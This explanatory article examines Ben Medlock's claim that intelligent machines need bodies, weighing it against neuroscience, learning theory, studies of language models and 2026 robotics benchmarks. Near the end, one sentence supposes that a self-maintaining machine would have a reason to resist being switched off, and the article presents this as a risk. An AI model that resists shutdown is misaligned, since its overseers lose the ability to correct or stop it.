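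More recently, Medlock has become interested in how AI affects society. According to the Cambridge Better Futures Programme, he set out in 2025 to study the rising costs of an ageing population and a changing climate, growing inequality of wealth, and the nationalism and populism that go with it. He wants to find ways to make society fairer and opportunities more equal. He plans to develop a framework for assessing how increasingly advanced AI is likely to affect each of these problems, including "both the opportunity and danger" for society.

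## Why he thought intelligence needs a body

Medlock first explained why an intelligent machine would need a body in his December 2014 column for VentureBeat, more than two years before the Aeon essay. He wrote that copying the way a brain makes decisions would not be enough, because the brain sits in a body that lives in the natural world. A truly intelligent machine would have to "inhabit a similarly complex 'body'" and interact with the world in meaningful ways.

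Researchers mostly use "embodied cognition", his term for this idea, to mean that thinking in people and animals depends not only on the brain but also on having a body that acts in an environment. Medlock applied it to machines, which is a much stronger claim. Someone can accept that people think with their bodies and still expect a machine to think without one, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Medlock argues for the stronger claim in the essay but not in the column, which gives the idea only a few sentences.

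### The argument of the essay

Medlock begins by rejecting an idea he finds tempting, that conscious thought is a layer on top of more primitive systems, such as the ones that run the heart and stomach. If that were true, engineers could build the top layer without a body.

Medlock thought AI took a wrong turn in the 1950s, when researchers tried to imitate conscious reasoning with symbols and logic. They wrote facts such as "a cat is an animal" as formulas, then combined many of them so that a computer could work out whether a cat is likely to chase a mouse. This worked in small artificial worlds, such as the simulated blocks that SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, moved in response to typed instructions. The approach failed on real problems, where words are ambiguous and categories have blurred edges. Researchers later turned to machine learning, which he considered a great practical success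 but still far from human thought.

The rest of his argument goes roughly like this:

1. The mind is not a separate layer. Reasoning grew out of the systems that keep the body alive, and it still depends on them.
2. Because people have had to survive, they carry rich models of their bodies and surroundings.
3. These models let people deal with a new problem after seeing only a few examples.
4. A machine learning algorithm has no such models and starts from nothing each time.
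5. Human-like AI is therefore unlikely unless algorithms get some kind of long-term, embodied relationship with their environment.

### From cells to reasoning

Medlock traces intelligence back to single cells. He relies on James Shapiro, a biologist at the University of Chicago, who argued in 2005 that complex cells change their own DNA in response to their surroundings and so help the organism adapt. In the standard account, mutations happen regardless of what the organism needs, and natural selection keeps the useful ones. Medlock supports Shapiro's view with two facts, quoted in Mind Matters. Mammals' immune systems duplicate stretches of DNA to make effective antibodies, and at least 43% of the human genome consists of DNA that can move from one place to another.

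Many biologists dispute Shapiro's account, and neither fact supports it much. Immune cells vary their antibody genes largely at random, and the body then multiplies the cells whose antibodies happen to work, which is mutation and selection on a small scale. Most of the mobile DNA can no longer move, and DNA can move without the cell moving it for a purpose.

Medlock admits that going from clever cells to human intelligence is "a bit of a leap". But his argument doesn't depend on Shapiro's ideas, because under ordinary natural selection, reasoning would also have evolved from older systems that regulate the body.

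Medlock finds better support in the work of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whose 1994 book *Descartes' Error* he quotes. Damasio studied patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobes that connects emotion with decisions. Some of them still did well on intelligence tests but made ruinous choices about money and work. Damasio concluded that people use bodily feelings to narrow down their options before they reason about them. If he is right, the body not only shaped how thinking evolved but is still part of how people think.

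This is still evidence only about people. Evolution had to build reasoning from existing parts, but engineers can start somewhere else, and some have built machines with the separate top layer that Medlock rejected. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of its kind. A humanoid robot used it in a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. Another model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

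The robot succeeded 96% of the time, though DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts or how fast it worked. Anthropic found a similar division of labour useful in its tests. Its language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real tasks by supervising a controller that had already learned how to move.

### What a person knows about a cat

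Medlock's main example is a cat. An algorithm may need millions of photographs to recognise cats reliably, but a person thinking about a cat can picture how it moves, hear it purr and feel the coming scratch.

Suppose someone familiar with house cats meets a serval, a long-legged African wild cat, for the first time. She expects it to have claws, to jump well and to dislike being touched by a stranger. A program that has only learned to label photographs of house cats has none of these expectations. AI researchers would call much of what she knows common sense, the everyday knowledge of how things behave that people bring to new situations without being taught it. If Medlock is right, a good deal of common sense comes from having a body.

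Prior knowledge certainly reduces the number of examples a learner needs, and a standard result in learning theory shows by how much. Suppose the learner has to find the right rule among N candidates, and settles on any rule that fits all the examples so far. To be 95% sure that this rule is wrong no more than 10% of the time, it is enough to see m examples, where:

m = (ln N + ln 20) / 0.1

With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, m is about 7,000. If prior knowledge rules out all but 100 of them, m falls to 76.

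But the formula works the same way wherever the knowledge came from. A learner that ruled out the bad candidates by reading about cats needs as few examples as one that ruled them out by getting scratched. Medlock's argument shows that a fast learner needs a lot of prior knowledge. To show that it needs a body, he would also have to show that it can't get this knowledge without one.

He could reply that people never put some of this knowledge into words, or describe it only roughly. Most people know how firmly to hold a struggling cat, but few could write it down.

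### Testing what language leaves out

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how much of this knowledge language models have. They had four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated in two large surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. The models received instructions matching those given to people. Some questions were about general qualities, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Others were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or about movement, such as how much they experience it by using their torso.

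People don't agree perfectly about such things, so the researchers used the agreement between one person and another as the standard. The table shows how often they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less well than people agreed with each other:

| Subject of the questions | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 comparisons | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
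| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models did worse as the questions got closer to bodily experience, which is what Medlock's argument predicts. Models trained on images as well as text matched people more closely on questions about visual qualities, so another source of experience seems to help.

However, all six matches on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. Access to images can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini also had access to them and matched people on none of those questions. GPT-4 may have learned more from its data. All four models are now several generations old, so the study is weak evidence that current models have the same gap.

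Xu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people born with limited vision understood colours in much the same way as sighted people. No one can learn what red looks like by touch, so the people with limited vision must have got much of that knowledge from language.

### Starting from scratch

Medlock's claim that an algorithm starts from scratch each time was a fair description of most systems in 2017. He knew of an exception, a line of research called inductive transfer, in which a system uses what it learned on earlier tasks to help it learn a new one. He called this work important but thought it "questionable" that the approach would capture anything like the richness of people's bodily models.

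This part of the essay has aged worst. A large language model performs inductive transfer on an enormous scale. Developers train it once on a vast range of text, and it can then take on a new task after a few examples, or from an instruction alone. The field achieved this mostly by making models and datasets bigger, not by giving the models bodies. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which publishes a report every five years, put "the Scaling Era" in the title of its 2026 edition, as Smith (2026) notes in *AIhub monthly digest*.

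Medlock could answer that the first round of training takes an enormous amount of data. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train the 2020 model GPT-3. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that, and their bodies may be part of the reason. But Medlock counts everything that has happened since the first complex cells as part of a person's preparation. If those billions of years of evolution count as training, people no longer seem to learn from so little.

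A body could still make learning easier. A child who wants to know what happens when a cup goes over the edge of a table can push it. Someone who can only watch has to wait for a cup to fall and then work out what caused it. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, accept that a machine may discover causes faster if it can act and so choose what it observes. But they argue that a machine without a body could learn the same things from enough of the right data. They see moving through space as just one kind of action, and using language as another.

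### Giving a language model a body

If intelligence needs a body from the start, a model that learned mostly from text and images should be bad at controlling one. Until recently, such models were. But in September 2026, an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams calls the fifth version of the painting "astonishingly good" in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026).

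One painting isn't much evidence, but Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a proper test. The company gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and layout.

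The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. It succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the piano task, adding numbers with an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Astra applied what it already knew to an unfamiliar body after only five tries, which is close to what Medlock thought people's bodily models made possible.

In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. A simulation leaves out some of the difficulties of real objects.

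Tests on real robots show similar weaknesses, but also rapid improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which AI models control a two-armed robot. The test has 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time. The newer model could also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

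Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several such tests. Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On the five tests it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks on which the best system succeeded at least 80% of the time rose from a quarter in August 2026 to 43% by late November. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

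These results are a serious problem for Medlock's argument. He expected general ability to depend on having a body, but the models became good at language, mathematics and programming first, and that general ability seems to have made them better at using a body. Some of the improvement may come from robot data in the models' training, but that data would still come from other bodies, not from long experience with their own.

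Medlock's best remaining reply is that the models' knowledge comes from people who had bodies. Everything they were trained on about cats came from someone who had seen, held or at least heard about one. That may well be true, but it would mean that an intelligent machine needs access to what embodied creatures have learned, which is much easier to arrange than a body.

### What would count as a body

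Medlock put the word "body" in quotation marks in his column, and neither the column nor the essay says exactly what would qualify. The essay's phrase about a long-term, embodied relationship with the environment contains at least two requirements. The machine has to act on its surroundings and sense what happens, and it has to keep learning from this over time. The essay also suggests a third, because Medlock suspects that the need to survive is what makes human intelligence so flexible. Here is how three kinds of machine compare:

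| | Acts and senses the result | Keeps learning from it | Has to keep itself going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that only reads and writes text | Only within a conversation | No | No |
| Software agent with lasting memory that works on the web | Yes, on websites and files | Yes, through its notes | No |
| Robot run by a model that never changes | Yes, on physical objects | No | No |

The software agent meets more of these requirements than the robot, although only the robot has a body in the ordinary sense. A robot could spend ten years in a factory and learn nothing. Web agents already have a simple version of the relationship, if that is what Medlock meant. If he meant physical contact with the world, which they lack, he would need to explain why pushing a cup can teach something that running a program and reading the error message can't.

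None of the three has to sustain itself, and Beaulieu and Kriegman think this is the real difference. A living body constantly builds and repairs itself, and it can develop new ways of sensing the world when they help it survive. People do all of this work for a robot, so they call such machines "glamour muscles", which look like a living body but don't function like one. A phone can warn its owner that the battery is low, but nothing is at stake for the phone, because it will work just as well if someone charges it the next day.

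Their example of an alternative is an experiment by Gordon Pask, a British pioneer of cybernetics. He grew metal threads in a chemical solution and supplied energy for further growth only to those that responded to sound. The threads became sensitive to sound even though nobody had designed a microphone. By this standard, a computer program that had to maintain itself could be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

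This is probably the best version of Medlock's idea, because it explains why the survival of the body might matter and doesn't depend on arms and legs. But it also makes the idea harder to defend as a requirement for intelligence, since AI systems with nothing at stake have proved famous theorems. At most, self-maintenance might be necessary for something narrower, such as developing a sense or a purpose that no designer had planned. A machine that maintains itself would also be risky to build, because it would have a reason to resist being switched off.

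### A reading the essay doesn't support

In 2020, Mind Matters presented the essay as evidence that people "are not mere smart robots, even at the biological level". The site supports the Walter Bradley Center, which promotes what it calls human exceptionalism, the view that humans are different in kind from everything else. The article adds its own argument that machines don't want anything because they aren't alive.

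That argument has something in common with Medlock's emphasis on survival, but the essay doesn't support human exceptionalism. Shapiro's claim is about complex cells in general, which yeast and oak trees also have. If such cells are intelligent, humans are less exceptional. Medlock also ends by urging researchers to think about how to give machines what living things have, and he never argues that machines can't have it.
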